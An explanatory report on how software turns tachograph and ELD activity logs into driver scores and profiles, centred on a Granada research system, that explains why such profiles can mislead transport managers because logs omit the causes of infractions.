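# Driver profiles built from activity logs: how they can mislead managers

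## What driver logs record and how managers use them

A driver profile is a software-generated summary of how a professional driver works, based on data that the vehicle and driver produce on the road. It can be a score, a place in a ranking or a behavioural type such as "prefers long days". Haulage and coach firms can use profiles to decide who gets which route, who needs coaching, who earns a bonus and who faces discipline. The data usually come from an activity log, a time-stamped record of when a driver was driving, doing other work, or taking a break or rest. Governments require these logs because tired drivers cause crashes, and firms have since found other uses for them. A log gives times and durations but hardly ever the reasons for them. A manager may learn from it that a driver broke a rule or drove fewer hours than a colleague, but not whether traffic, a slow customer or the route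 was the cause.

### The recording devices

In Europe, most lorries over 3.5 tonnes and most buses and coaches must carry a sealed recording device called a tachograph. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) requires a digital tachograph to record distance and speed, the time, the driver's identity and activity, certain vehicle positions, and technical data on calibration, repairs, faults and "events". An event is an abnormal operation of the device that may point to fraud, so traffic jams and closed roads are not recorded as events.

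Much of the record depends on the driver. The driver must correctly set a switch on the tachograph that distinguishes driving, "other work", "availability" (standing by for work), and breaks and rest. A personal card stores these activities, so the record moves with the driver between vehicles. The driver adds work done away from the vehicle to the card by hand.

Newer tachographs also store the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day, at border crossings, at each loading or unloading, and after every three hours of accumulated driving. The regulation forbids permanent storage of any other position. A tachograph file can therefore show that a lorry was at a loading bay at noon, but not which road it took to get there. The newer devices also record whether the vehicle was carrying goods or passengers, but the required data do not include what the goods were.

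The American counterpart is the electronic logging device (ELD), required since December 2017 for most drivers who had to keep daily records of their hours. It connects to the engine, so it detects driving automatically. According to J. J. Keller's *Electronic Logging Device (ELD)*, a guide from a firm that sells compliance services, the device records the date, time, location, engine hours and miles, and identifies the driver, the vehicle and the firm. It records these whenever the driver's status changes and at least once an hour while the vehicle moves. *Driver responsibilities*, a federal rule in the online code of US regulations (eCFR), gives the driver four statuses: off duty, sleeper berth, driving, and on duty but not driving. The driver also enters any trailer and shipping document numbers and any applicable annotations. The rules do not require an ELD to record speed, braking or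 steering.

Many firms collect those things anyway through telematics, the sensor and location data that a vehicle sends to the firm. In *Labor Under Many Eyes*, her study of long-haul truckers, Karen Levy explains that the legally required logger is often one module in a larger "fleet management system". Such a system can report how fast a truck is going, how much fuel it burns and whether the driver has left the recommended route. Some systems include cameras that watch the driver's eyelids for signs of tiredness. Levy argues that the legal mandate made this wider monitoring cheap to add, since every firm already had to buy a device.

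### An ordinary day as a log

Data exported for analysis may keep little of this detail. *Discovering and Explaining Driver Behaviour Under HoS Regulations* (Vellido, Fdez-Olivares and Pérez, 2023) uses tachograph logs from a company that sells prediction services to transport firms. Each entry has five fields: driver, start, end, duration and activity. The activity is Driving, Other, Break or Idle. Here is an invented but ordinary day in the same format.

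| Driver | Start | End | Duration (min) | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 06:00 | 06:20 | 20 | Other |
| A | 06:20 | 08:30 | 130 | Driving |
| A | 08:30 | 08:50 | 20 | Break |
| A | 08:50 | 11:20 | 150 | Driving |
| A | 11:20 | 11:55 | 35 | Break |
| A | 11:55 | 12:40 | 45 | Other |
| A | 12:40 | 15:40 | 180 | Driving |
| A | 15:40 | 16:00 | 20 | Other |
| A | 16:00 | 06:00 (next day) | 840 | Break |

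Someone who knows the trade can guess what happened: a vehicle check, a long run with a coffee stop, lunch, a delivery, the drive back, some paperwork, and a night at home. But the 45 minutes of "Other" after lunch might be brisk unloading or a long wait for a free bay. The labels are deliberately broad. *On-duty and Off-duty*, a guide for drivers from British Columbia's vehicle safety authority (CVSE), lists as on-duty time inspecting and fuelling the vehicle, helping with the load, waiting to be loaded or dispatched, and waiting on the road because of an accident. The European label "other work" is broader in one respect, since it includes work for a different employer, even outside transport. In the last row, as in the Granada data, a night's sleep has the same label as a coffee stop and can be distinguished only by its length.

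### The hours rules

Whether Driver A did anything wrong depends on the hours-of-service rules, the legal limits on driving and working time. In the European Union, *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) sets these rules. After four and a half hours of driving, a driver must take a break of at least 45 minutes, unless a rest period begins. The driver may split that break into a part of at least 15 minutes followed by a part of at least 30. A driver may drive for up to nine hours a day, or ten on up to two days a week. The regulation also limits driving to 56 hours in a week and 90 in any two consecutive weeks.

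Under the regulation, a break is for recuperation only, while a rest is time drivers may use as they like. A regular daily rest lasts at least 11 hours, or 12 if the driver splits it into parts of three and nine hours. A reduced daily rest lasts at least nine hours but less than 11, and a driver may take at most three between two weekly rests. The daily rest must fall within 24 hours of the end of the previous one, so a day that starts late or runs long leaves less time for rest that night.

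Since 1 July 2026, these limits have also applied to vans over 2.5 tonnes in international goods transport, which must now carry a smart tachograph (European Labour Authority, *New EU rules for light commercial vehicles*).

In the United States, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates truck drivers' hours. According to its *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a driver who has had 10 consecutive hours off duty may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty. Drivers must stop driving for 30 minutes after eight hours of driving, and they may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight. Both sets of rules make exceptions for some kinds of trouble on the road.

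The table shows that Driver A drove 130 + 150 = 280 minutes before the second break, over the legal limit of 270. The 20-minute coffee stop and 35-minute lunch were long enough to count as the first and second parts of a split break, respectively, but lunch began ten minutes late. Driver A otherwise complied with the law, driving 460 minutes in all (seven hours and 40 minutes) and then resting for 14 hours. The same day would not breach the American rules, because the driver never reached eight hours at the wheel.

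### Log, infraction list, score and profile

The table is a log. Software that applies the European rules to it would produce an infraction list with one entry, for driving ten minutes over the limit without a sufficient break. An infraction is a recorded breach of a rule, whatever the cause. This entry would be the same whether Driver A had ignored the clock, a planner had made the morning run ten minutes too long, or the lay-by at 11:10 had been full.

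A score reduces the list of infractions to one number. Suppose the firm gives every driver 100 points at the start of the month and deducts five for each infraction. With no other infractions, Driver A ends the month on 95. The firm chose the five-point deduction, and a firm that deducted points by the minute, or ignored overruns of less than 15 minutes, would get a different score from the same log. A manager who sees only the 95 can't tell what happened that day, because skipping a night's rest would also have lost the driver five points.

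A score is the simplest kind of profile; other profiles rank the driver or assign a type. One type that Vellido and colleagues derived from their logs covers drivers who usually split their rests and rarely work extended days. A long run of days like the one in the table would push Driver A towards this type. The log and the infraction list describe particular hours on particular days, whereas the profile describes a person. Readers can easily miss this change, and the profile encourages them to expect the same behaviour in future.

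Firms that let software produce such lists, scores or types, and then act on them, practise algorithmic management, which is the use of software to do or support managers' work, such as assigning tasks and monitoring, evaluating and disciplining workers. It ranges from mild forms, such as a screen that warns a dispatcher that a driver has 20 minutes of driving time left, to much stronger ones, such as a system that withholds the best-paid routes from every driver below 90 points without a manager looking at the cases.

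### Who reads the data, and for which decisions

Traffic managers, who match drivers to jobs, want to know who can legally take a run and who would suit it. Vellido and colleagues suggest that drivers who make full use of their driving hours could be given long-distance routes, and drivers who tend to split their rest could be given city deliveries. By that reasoning, Driver A, who split a break and stopped well short of nine hours, would seem to suit city work, even if nobody ever offered a longer run. The company behind the data also wanted to predict when a driver was close to an infraction, a more modest use that helps the driver as much as the firm.

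Safety managers work mainly from the infraction list, using it to decide whom to speak to, whom to retrain and, if a driver's infractions accumulate, whom to warn or suspend. Some of this is a legal duty in the European Union, where the drivers' hours regulation requires firms to instruct their drivers properly and check regularly that they follow the rules.

Inspectors also use these records. At the roadside, a driver in the EU must be able to produce records for the current day and the previous 56 days. Inspectors can check older records at the firm's premises, because firms must keep tachograph records for at least a year, according to the European Commission's *Driving & rest times*. Inspectors with the right equipment can also query a newer tachograph by radio while the lorry is moving, to help them choose which vehicles to stop. Under the European Union's tachograph regulation, the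 remote signal may prompt a check but may never lead to an automatic fine.

Data on truckers' behaviour can help insurers to price a fleet's risk, and Levy reports that the data are extremely valuable to them. They are also valuable to firms that sell services to truckers, such as overnight parking. These companies are the furthest removed from the driving itself, whereas a safety manager can at least ring Driver A and ask what happened at 11:10.

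### Why regulators and firms collect it

There is a serious case for keeping logs, because limits on driving time are worth little if nobody can check them, and a driver under pressure can easily falsify a paper log. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), the American rule that made ELDs compulsory, estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 562 injuries and save 26 lives a year. Levy, however, judges that the mandate has had limited success in making roads safer. The regulator also expected most of the financial benefit to come from reduced paperwork, which accounted for about $2.4 billion of the roughly $3.0 billion in yearly benefits. Fewer crashes accounted for less than $0.6 billion, which would not have covered the costs of about $1.8 billion on its own.

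Firms have their own reasons to check driver logs. A European transport firm is liable for infringements that its drivers commit, even in another country, although a member state may accept evidence that the firm could not reasonably be held responsible. The firm must organise work so that drivers can comply, and it must download and keep the data. A firm that never looked at its logs would itself be breaking the law. But checking them takes time that staff do not have. Vellido and colleagues describe experts who are each in charge of many drivers and cannot read what the devices produce, and companies that have become used to paying fines instead of preventing infractions. Software that reduces thousands of rows to a page therefore meets a real need.

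Drivers can also benefit from the record, which may show that a dispatcher's schedule was impossible. Under the American rule, neither the driver nor the firm can overwrite the original entries. The rule also prohibits harassment, which it defines narrowly as the firm using information from the ELD, or from technology tied to it, in a way that the firm knew or should have known would make a driver break the hours rules or drive while ill or fatigued.

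FMCSA considered ELDs highly effective at monitoring driving time but wanted other evidence to verify the hours drivers spend working without driving. American firms must therefore keep up to eight supporting documents for each 24-hour period on duty, such as bills of lading, dispatch records, expense receipts, messages sent through the fleet system and payroll records. For Driver A, a delivery note with a time on it might show whether the 45 minutes after lunch were spent unloading or waiting at the gate. A firm may well have such documents, but software that builds profiles from the activity log alone, as the Granada system does, does not use them.

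## How software turns an activity log into a driver profile

The Granada system is a useful example because Vellido and colleagues describe each step from the raw log to the finished profile and explain where the result could mislead. The method goes back to *Driver Activity Recognition by Means of Temporal HTN Planning* (Fernandez-Olivares and Perez, 2020). Fernandez-Olivares and Perez also led *JACOB*, a publicly funded University of Granada project to build an assistant for transport decisions under the European rules on drivers' hours.

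For the 2023 study, a company supplied two weeks of tachograph logs for each of 290 drivers, mostly on deliveries within Spain. The software works out the legal role of every activity, looks for infractions, sorts days into types, and then groups drivers by their mix of day types.

### Labelling the activities

A raw log lists a 39-minute stop only as "Break". Whether that stop is an idle pause or the first part of a split break depends on what comes before and after it. To tell the two apart, Vellido-Expósito, Fernández-Olivares and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Driver Behavior Compliance under HoS Regulations*, wrote the European hours-of-service rules as a grammar. A working week consists of days, a day of driving sequences, and a sequence of single activities, much as a sentence consists of clauses and a clause of words. Each rule of the grammar has a condition. For example, a pause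 counts as a full break if it lasts at least 45 minutes but less than three hours. Another rule builds a basic sequence one activity at a time and keeps a running total of the driving minutes.

A hierarchical planner applies this grammar to the log. A planner is a program that normally searches for the steps to a goal, and a hierarchical one does so by breaking a large task into smaller ones until only basic actions remain. Because the log already contains the steps, the Granada group instead used the planner to search for a legal week that those steps could make up. When a row does not fit the rule being tried, the planner backs up and tries another. If no rule fits, it marks the activity as illegal but still labels any smaller parts it can recognise.

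The software adds several labels to each row, including the type of day (normal, with up to nine hours of driving, or extended, with more), whether the driver took the break in one part or two, and whether the activity was legal.

In one published example, from the evening of 11 January 2017, Driver 1 drove for four minutes, stopped for 39, drove for another hour and a half with short interruptions, and then stopped for the night at 20:01, for just over 11 hours. The software labels the 39-minute stop as the first part of a split break and the night as the second. But the driver had driven for only 95 minutes in total, far below the legal limit for driving without a break, and the rows contain no evidence that the driver was splitting a break.

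The 2022 paper contains a stranger example. Driver 3 began at 09:55, drove for two minutes, paused for 44, drove for two more minutes and paused for 74. The driver may have been moving a lorry around a yard while waiting for a loading bay. The software labels the two pauses as parts of a split break and the whole day as extended driving, in three sequences, but the driving entries add up to only four hours and 13 minutes. The software seems to have based the extended driving label on the number of sequences rather than the hours driven. Vellido-Expósito and colleagues checked randomly chosen sequences by hand and found the labels appropriate, so this may be an isolated fault. But the 2023 system uses the same labelling method, and if the fault carried over, some drivers who "frequently" take extended days may only have had days with many interruptions.

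### Finding infractions and near misses

The planner can mark a row as illegal but cannot identify the reason. It constantly backs out of dead ends during a normal search, and it has no simple way to distinguish these from dead ends caused by a real breach. Vellido and colleagues therefore added a second module that runs a list of tests on every sequence the planner failed to label in full.

Each test has the form *f*(*a*<sub>start</sub>, *a*<sub>end</sub>) ∘ *V*. Here *f* is a value the software computes from a stretch of the log, such as total driving time, ∘ is a comparison such as "greater than", and *V* is a limit or a label. The test for the break rule checks whether the driving time in a sequence exceeds 270 minutes. Driver A's late lunch would put the driving time over this limit, so the software would report excessive driving without breaks. Other tests detect too much driving in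 a day, a daily rest missing its second part, and a rest taken too late. The software labels sequences that match no test "unknown". Because the tests are logical statements, an expert can add new ones or change them when the law changes.

The paper describes this module as identifying the causes of infractions. "Cause" here means the rule that the driver broke and the log rows that record the breach, which is useful to a manager facing thousands of rows. The module does not identify the reasons for the breach that a manager would want to know before a disciplinary meeting, such as a full lay-by or an impossible schedule.

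The tests can miss breaches that involve tiny margins, so the software labels the log a second time with slightly looser limits and compares the two versions. In the published example, a driver drives for 57 minutes, pauses for three, drives for two and pauses for 16. Under the strict limits, the 16-minute pause is long enough to count as the first part of a split break, and the planner cannot fit the sequence into a legal day. Under the looser limits, the same pause counts as a short stop of no legal importance, and every row becomes legal. The user can see from the comparison which row made the difference.

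The regulation sets minimum lengths for breaks, not maximum ones, so resting for an extra minute is not in itself an offence. According to Vellido and colleagues, the problem arises when the driver then carries on as if no break had started and the following breaks no longer fit. They suggest that drivers probably do this without noticing, which is a sensible guess for a margin of a minute or two. But a driver who noticed and was waiting for a gate to open would leave the same record.

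### Treating days as documents

After the software has compared a log with the law, the next module looks for patterns, using methods developed for analysing text. It turns each activity into a "word" made of four labels: the activity, the type of day, the type of break and the exact kind of work, break or rest. All the words from one day form a "document". Doc2Vec then learns to represent each document as a list of 200 numbers, so that documents with similar words in similar contexts get similar numbers. The software can then compare working days of quite different lengths by measuring the distance between their lists.

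At this step, the software drops the exact durations and clock times. The rationale is that a summary of the day doesn't need them, since the labels already reflect the durations that matter legally. That is true for breaks and rests but not for other work. Twenty minutes of unloading and three hours of it become the same word if the other labels match. A day that starts at six in the morning can also look identical to one that starts at ten at night. This step therefore removes evidence of long stops at awkward hours, which are among the few signs of a difficult customer in an activity log.

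The software groups the days with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds areas where many points lie close together and leaves out isolated points as "noise". Vellido and colleagues first separated days with infractions from fully legal ones, so that the groups would reflect differences other than legality. They settled on eight types of legal day and seven with infractions. An expert then wrote a short description of the most typical day in each group.

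How good are these groups? Nobody had sorted the days beforehand, so there was no correct answer to compare them with. The authors relied on expert inspection and on three measures of how compact and well separated the groups were. One of them, the silhouette coefficient, compares a day's average distance from the other days in its own group (*c*) with its average distance from the days in the nearest other group (*n*):

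*s* = (*n* − *c*) / max(*c*, *n*)

A value near 1 means the day fits its group well, a value near 0 means the groups overlap, and a negative value suggests the day belongs in another group. HDBSCAN beat the other algorithms on both sets of days, which the authors attribute mostly to its tolerance of noise. Most of the methods indicated about eight groups for legal days, but the results for days with infractions were less stable.

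A similar method gave very different numbers in Megala and Venkatesan's *Driving Sequence Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance* (2025). They used much the same labels and also treated days as documents, but with HDBSCAN they got 44 groups and a silhouette of −0.036. They also tried K-means, in which the number of groups is chosen in advance, with 20 to 29 groups. Their paper is careless in places (it gives the abbreviation for a normal driving day three different meanings), and its data may differ from Granada's, so it is weak evidence against the Granada result. Still, a manager who reads that a firm's drivers have eight kinds of day should know that the number depends on the data, the algorithm and the expert.

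### From types of day to types of driver

To profile the drivers, the software counts how often each one had each type of legal day and converts the counts into shares. Vellido and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified example that has four types of day. Two of their drivers look like this:

| Type of day | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks in two parts, full daily rest | 50% | 20% |
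| Breaks in one piece, full daily rest | 10% | 80% |
| Breaks in two parts, reduced daily rest | 30% | 0% |
| Breaks in one piece, reduced daily rest | 10% | 0% |

Driver 1 split breaks on 80% of days (50 + 30) and had a reduced daily rest on 40% (30 + 10). Driver 2 split breaks on only 20% of days and never had a reduced rest. The last step uses only shares like these. Its input doesn't include which customers the drivers served or how many days each share is based on.

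That step fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each driver as a point and assumes that the points come from several overlapping clouds:

*p*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> π<sub>*k*</sub> *N*(*x*; μ<sub>*k*</sub>, Σ<sub>*k*</sub>)

In this formula *x* is a driver's set of shares, π<sub>*k*</sub> is the proportion of drivers in cloud *k*, and *N* is a bell-shaped distribution with centre μ<sub>*k*</sub> and spread Σ<sub>*k*</sub>. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, starts with a rough guess at the clouds and calculates the probability that each driver belongs to each one. It then moves and reshapes the clouds to fit those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

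A person still has to choose the final grouping, and here the researchers relied on expert knowledge alone. The company had told them that the drivers worked similar routes in the same country, so they looked for a small number of groups that separated the data clearly, and chose five.

| Type | The authors' interpretation | Share of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No extended days; mostly takes rests uninterrupted | 8.6% |
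| 2 | Usually splits rests as much as possible; rarely takes extended days | 51.8% |
| 3 | Takes few extended days and seldom splits rests | 20.2% |
| 4 | No clear tendency; seems flexible | 14.4% |
| 5 | Tends to split rests as much as possible; frequently takes extended days | 5.0% |

The descriptions of Types 1 and 3 are hard to tell apart, and a driver near the boundary could be assigned to either. Two weeks of data also provide little evidence of a driver's type. If a driver worked ten legal days in that time, each day moves a share by ten percentage points, so a single week of unusual jobs could change the driver's type. The study inspected the groups and compared their scores, but two weeks of data could not show whether drivers kept the same type over the following months. A firm would need to know that before using the types to plan work.

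### The authors' two warnings

When Vellido and colleagues first included days with infractions, the software tended to group drivers by how often they broke the rules and in what way. Drivers who overran their breaks, for instance, ended up together. The researchers removed those days from the profiles, though a safety manager might have liked the result. They explain that tachograph data alone cannot show whether a driver broke a rule on purpose, was following a bad plan or met something unexpected on the road. They believe managers should examine infractions case by case and not make decisions without knowing the real reason. Commercial services are less cautious. For example, ASGTRANS's *Driver Control*, a monthly tachograph report for transport firms, ranks drivers by the number and amount of their infractions.

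Leaving those days out protects drivers from one kind of unfair label, but it also skews the profile toward days that went to plan. Driver A's day would be left out because lunch began ten minutes late. If lunch had begun on time, the day would have counted as a legal one with a split break. Days near a legal limit are the most likely to exceed it, so a driver whose long days often overrun in traffic could lose those days from the profile and look like someone who rarely works long hours.

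The paper's other warning is that the profiles themselves "could be misleading" because they take no account of the routes that drivers were given. The researchers propose combining the driver types with distance, vehicle and cargo, so that a manager could see how a driver works on a particular kind of route. They expect decisions made on that basis to be free of bias, which is a stronger claim than any they tested.

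The paper proposes using the profiles only to match drivers to routes, and reports that experts welcomed any information that made this easier. It does not recommend using the types to rank or punish anyone. Matching still matters to drivers, since routes affect their pay, hours and nights away from home.

### Does splitting rests show a preference?

A log can show that a driver often did something without showing that the driver wanted to. Vellido and colleagues' table of types records that about half of the drivers *usually split* their rests, but the text beside it concludes that more than half *prefer* to split them. Their future assistant would go further, suggesting plans to drivers based on "preference patterns" drawn from past behaviour.

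Inferring a driver's preference from a log requires knowing that the driver could have acted differently. Often the day's work determines what the driver does. *Scheduling Long Distance Transport Operations under Labor Regulations* (Tobar-Fernández, 2026) describes haulage jobs made up of loading and unloading operations, each with a fixed place and a time window. Once a firm assigns a job to a vehicle, that vehicle must complete every operation within its window. A driver with one delivery slot at ten and another at noon may take two short breaks because the gaps between jobs are short. If that driver swapped jobs for a month with someone who takes breaks differently, their break patterns might swap as well.

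The software's definitions add to the problem. It counted Driver 1's evening stop as half of a split break, although the driver had hardly driven, and it counted Driver 3's long waits between two-minute moves the same way. The word "flexible" for the fourth type also goes beyond the data. Drivers with a mixture of days may be adaptable, or their firm may give them whatever work is left.

Split breaks may still reflect a driver's habits, since the rules leave drivers some choice about when to stop. If the company was right that the drivers worked similar routes, differences between them are more likely to reflect habits than they would be in a mixed fleet. The evidence would be better if a driver kept splitting breaks across different customers, vehicles and planners when the schedule allowed a full 45 minutes. A manager could also ask the driver. Until then, "often split breaks on the work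 assigned" is an accurate description that leaves the reason open.

The wording matters most when managers act on it. Suppose a firm assigns a driver to city deliveries because the profile shows a preference for short breaks. City work then produces more short breaks, and the next profile appears to confirm the first.

### Later work and summaries by language models

Vellido and colleagues planned to add vehicle and cargo data next. No such study appears on the publication list of Vellido Expósito, who left the university in April 2023, or in the University of Granada's *Publikationen von Juan Fernández Olivares*, which runs to 2023. Fernández-Olivares has since turned to studying whether language models can write the rule models that hierarchical planners need. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) found that only 1%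 of the hierarchical models generated were syntactically valid, compared with 20% of ordinary planning models.

The Granada group left it to an expert to put the pattern into words, but other developers have automated that step. *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (Thompson, Baig and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems that write reports for drivers from telematics or smartphone data, one in the United Kingdom and one in Nigeria. In the British system, fixed rules choose the facts and the advice, and a language model only rewords the draft. Even so, a sample report on a motorway trip tells the driver that two harsh accelerations "suggest a rushed driving style" and recommends leaving a few minutes earlier, although a short slip road would explain them just as well.

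The paper has a good rule for such cases, which is that the system should leave out any claim the data cannot support. The feedback in Nigeria left out speeding for this reason, because there was no reliable digital record of speed limits. But the rule was not applied to "rushed". The Nigerian weekly reports also mention congestion, rough roads and bad weather to sound fair to the driver, though the data listed for these reports include no measurement of traffic or weather. A reader could easily mistake this general sympathy for an account of what happened on a particular trip.

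The reports may still do some good. Among the 30 British drivers, recorded unsafe events fell from about 43 per 100 kilometres to 23 while they received reports, and to 15 in the three weeks afterwards. There was no control group, so Thompson and colleagues rightly avoid saying that the reports caused the drop. Their reports also go to the drivers themselves, who can dismiss a wrong explanation because they remember the trip, whereas a manager has no memory of it to check the explanation against.

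In April 2025 Motive (2025), an American fleet-software company, launched AI Coach, a video avatar with scripts that language models write for each driver. The company advertised that it would cut coaching work by up to 100%. Transport Topics' *Motive Focuses on AI for Fleets at Vision Conference* reports that the script draws on the driver's events in the past week and their effect on the safety score. FleetOwner's *Motive debuts AI Coach* reports that the software picks the behaviours that affect the score most and that fleet managers have little to do with the sessions. The score, which began as a rough summary of events, therefore determines what the driver is coached on. In 2026 Motive extended the coaching to fuel use and compliance.

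CCJ's *Samsara introduces new AI capabilities* describes an "AI ride-along" from Samsara, another supplier. It records perhaps 10 to 30 minutes of driving, gives the driver's manager an AI-generated summary and assigns training. Firms can choose whether to tell the driver about it.

A Samsara executive quoted in Overdrive's *Samsara unveils AI-powered truck driver coach during Super Bowl* also says that the company's coaching avatar "understands the context of a driver's trip". This may be partly true. Cameras can capture a car cutting in front of a lorry, which no tachograph records, and Transport Topics' *Samsara Highlights Expanded AI-Powered Safety Platform* lists trip conditions among the factors the company uses to rank safety events. But a road-facing camera does not show that a dispatcher sent the lorry out an hour late. A more capable language model would write a clearer summary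 and might be better at indicating uncertainty, but it could not recover a reason that nobody had recorded.

The same article reports that one Samsara customer, Jordan Carriers, has a single safety manager overseeing 1,000 drivers, which leaves 2.4 minutes per driver in a 40-hour week. The system sends minor events to drivers for self-review so the manager can concentrate on serious ones. This is a sensible use of the manager's time, but it also means that anyone at the firm will usually read only the automated account of most drivers.

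### The argument to be tested

The warnings from Granada concern one system, and its authors did not study what managers did with the profiles. The wider case that such profiles mislead managers needs four premises, each of which could turn out to be false:

1. **Activity logs omit causes and conditions.** They leave out why a driver broke a rule and what the route, vehicle, cargo and schedule demanded.
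2. **The omitted causes and conditions differ systematically between drivers.** If delays and difficult routes fell on everyone at random, they would tend to even out over enough days. They distort comparisons when the same drivers keep getting them.
3. **Managers credit the resulting differences to the driver.** A manager who knew the routes well, or who asked before judging, could correct for what the log leaves out.
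4. **Decisions follow from those judgements.** Managers, or software acting for them, use the profiles to assign work, coach, reward or discipline.

If all four are true, some drivers will gain or lose work, pay or reputation because of circumstances that they did not control.

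## Infractions recorded without their causes

An infraction alone does not show whether the driver was at fault, because fault depends on what the driver knew, what else the driver could have done and who planned the day. Driver A's ten-minute overrun before lunch, for example, could have had at least seven causes.

| Cause | What may have happened to Driver A | Where a manager might find evidence |
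|---|---|---|
| Driver's choice | Saw the time and carried on to a preferred café | The driver's account; position data showing the stops passed |
| Misjudged minutes | Thought there were ten minutes left | The driver's account; other overruns of a few minutes |
| Impossible schedule | The planner allowed too little time for the run and a break | The job sheet; colleagues' times on the same run |
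| Delay at a customer | Crept forward in a queue at the gate, which the device recorded as driving | The site's gate log; the delivery note |
| Traffic or weather | An accident slowed the motorway | Traffic reports; speed data; camera footage |
| Lack of parking | The lay-by at 11:10 was full | The driver's account; sometimes a parking app |
| Recording error | A colleague moved the lorry while Driver A's card was still in the device | The colleague's account; yard cameras |

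These causes often combine. A planner may leave ten minutes of slack, roadworks may use them up, and Driver A may then pass an open lay-by because the customer turns late lorries away. A manager who has to classify that morning as either "driver" or "not driver" will be wrong with either choice. The missing causes can also protect a careless driver, who can skip breaks to get home early and then blame the traffic, because the manager can't disprove that from the activity log.

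### The case of driver39

Vellido and colleagues publish one full example of an infraction their software found, involving a driver labelled driver39 on 10 January 2017. The last column below, added here, keeps count of the driving.

| Start | End | Activity | Minutes | Driving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:12 | 14:17 | Driving | 125 | 125 |
| 14:17 | 14:40 | Break | 23 | 125 |
| 14:40 | 16:52 | Driving | 132 | 257 |
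| 16:52 | 17:25 | Break | 33 | 257 |
| 17:25 | 20:27 | Driving | 182 | 439 |
| 20:27 | 20:42 | Break | 15 | 439 |
| 20:42 | 21:54 | Driving | 72 | 511 |
| 21:54 | 21:59 | Break | 5 | 511 |
| 21:59 | 22:00 | Driving | 1 | 512 |
| 22:00 | 22:37 | Break | 37 | 512 |
| 22:37 | 23:21 | Driving | 44 | 556 |
| 23:21 | 08:53 | Break | 572 | 556 |

Stops of 23 and 33 minutes make a valid split break after 257 minutes of driving, and stops of 15 and 37 minutes make another after 255 more. The night's rest of nine hours and 32 minutes can count as a reduced daily rest. The software flags the total driving time as too much for a normal day. The driving rows add up to 556 minutes, or nine hours and 16 minutes.

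The rows don't show whether driver39 had already used both of the week's extensions to ten hours. If one was left, the day was lawful. Otherwise, the driver broke the law from 23:05, when the day's total reached nine hours, until 23:21.

The date makes the breach doubtful. 10 January 2017 was a Tuesday, and the European Union's regulation counts a week from midnight at the start of Monday. Two earlier days of more than nine hours' driving, with the legal breaks and the shortest legal rests, would take about 39 hours, but only 36 had passed when this shift began. Unless one of those days started on Sunday, driver39 is unlikely to have used both of that week's extensions. The software's nine-hour test appears to apply only after a third extended day in a week, but Vellido and colleagues describe a week as a run of days ending in a weekly rest. The software may therefore have counted long days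 from the previous calendar week. If so, it recorded an infraction because of how it defines a week, and the driver had not broken the rule.

The software also marks the wrong part of the day as illegal. It marks the four rows up to 17:25 as illegal and every later row as legal, although the total passed nine hours only at 23:05. The planner seems to have fitted the later rows into a normal day and left out the first four. A manager who relied on these marks would ask driver39 about the afternoon, when no infraction had occurred.

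A fair conversation with this driver would need answers to these questions:

- Did the driver do any driving before 12:12?
- On which days since Monday had the driver already driven for more than nine hours?
- When did the plan have the driver finishing, and who made the plan?
- What happened during the stops? The log contains no "Other" row, so on the record nobody loaded, unloaded or checked anything in 11 hours.
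- Why did the lorry move for one minute at 21:59?
- Where could the driver have parked before 23:05?
- Did the driver write down a reason or ring the dispatcher?

The answers might make things worse for the driver. Suppose driver39 spent the 33-minute "break" unloading and left the switch in the wrong position. The next pause long enough to complete a split break came at 22:00, so the driver would have driven 512 minutes without a legal break, against a limit of 270. That would be far more serious than a 16-minute overrun, and the software would have missed it.

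### Written reasons in European law

European legislators expected the device's record to need explaining. Article 12 of the 2006 regulation lets a driver exceed the limits to reach a suitable stopping place, but only as far as needed to protect people, the vehicle or the load, and only if road safety does not suffer. The driver must write the reason by hand on the record sheet, a printout from the device or the duty roster, no later than on arrival at the stopping place.

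*Regulation (EU) 2020/1054* added two allowances for drivers returning to base or home for a weekly rest. In exceptional circumstances, they may exceed the daily and weekly driving limits by up to an hour, or by up to two hours if they first take an uninterrupted 30-minute break and are heading for a regular weekly rest of at least 45 hours. They must write down the reason and make up the time with extra rest by the end of the third week afterwards. According to Trans.info's *EU Commission explain when truck drivers may exceed daily and weekly driving*, the limit of 90 hours' driving in a fortnight still applies.

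Driver39 could not have used the newer allowances, because the driver then took an ordinary night's rest. Looking for a safe place to stop might have qualified under the older allowance, if the driver wrote it down. But that note would be on paper or in a roster, and the five-field logs that the Granada team received have no column for it. A firm's database can therefore show an infraction without an explanation even when the firm has a lawful one in its other records.

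Trans.info's *Truck drivers pay fines for lack of parking infrastructure* reports that inspectors often reject a note that says only that the driver was looking for a suitable space, because they want to prevent abuse. Their caution is reasonable, since anyone can write that, but there is a real shortage of parking. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) estimates that the EU has around 380,000 lorry parking spaces and needs about 395,000, with the largest gaps in south-western and central Europe. Only 27% of transport operators found information about parking reliable. In the same research, 79% of drivers said they had faced a security threat or a dangerous situation while parked, so a driver who passes an empty space at night may have a good reason.

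Article 10 of the 2006 regulation places duties on firms and others who do not appear in the driver's log. Transport firms must organise work so that drivers can comply, and they may not pay drivers by distance or by the amount of goods carried if the payment endangers road safety or encourages infringements. The 2020 amendment extended this restriction to payment for speed of delivery. Consignors, freight forwarders, tour operators, contractors and driver agencies must also ensure that the schedules in their contracts respect the rules. A retailer that insists on a delivery slot that a driver cannot meet within the rules may be breaching the article, but the resulting infraction goes on the driver's record.

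### Exceptions and annotations in the United States

American drivers have a wider exception for bad conditions. Under eCFR's *§ 395.1 Scope of rules in this part*, a driver who meets adverse driving conditions and cannot safely finish the run in time may drive for up to two more hours. FMCSA's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to 2020 Changes to Hours of Service Regulations* (2020) adds that the extra time may not exceed the length of the delay.

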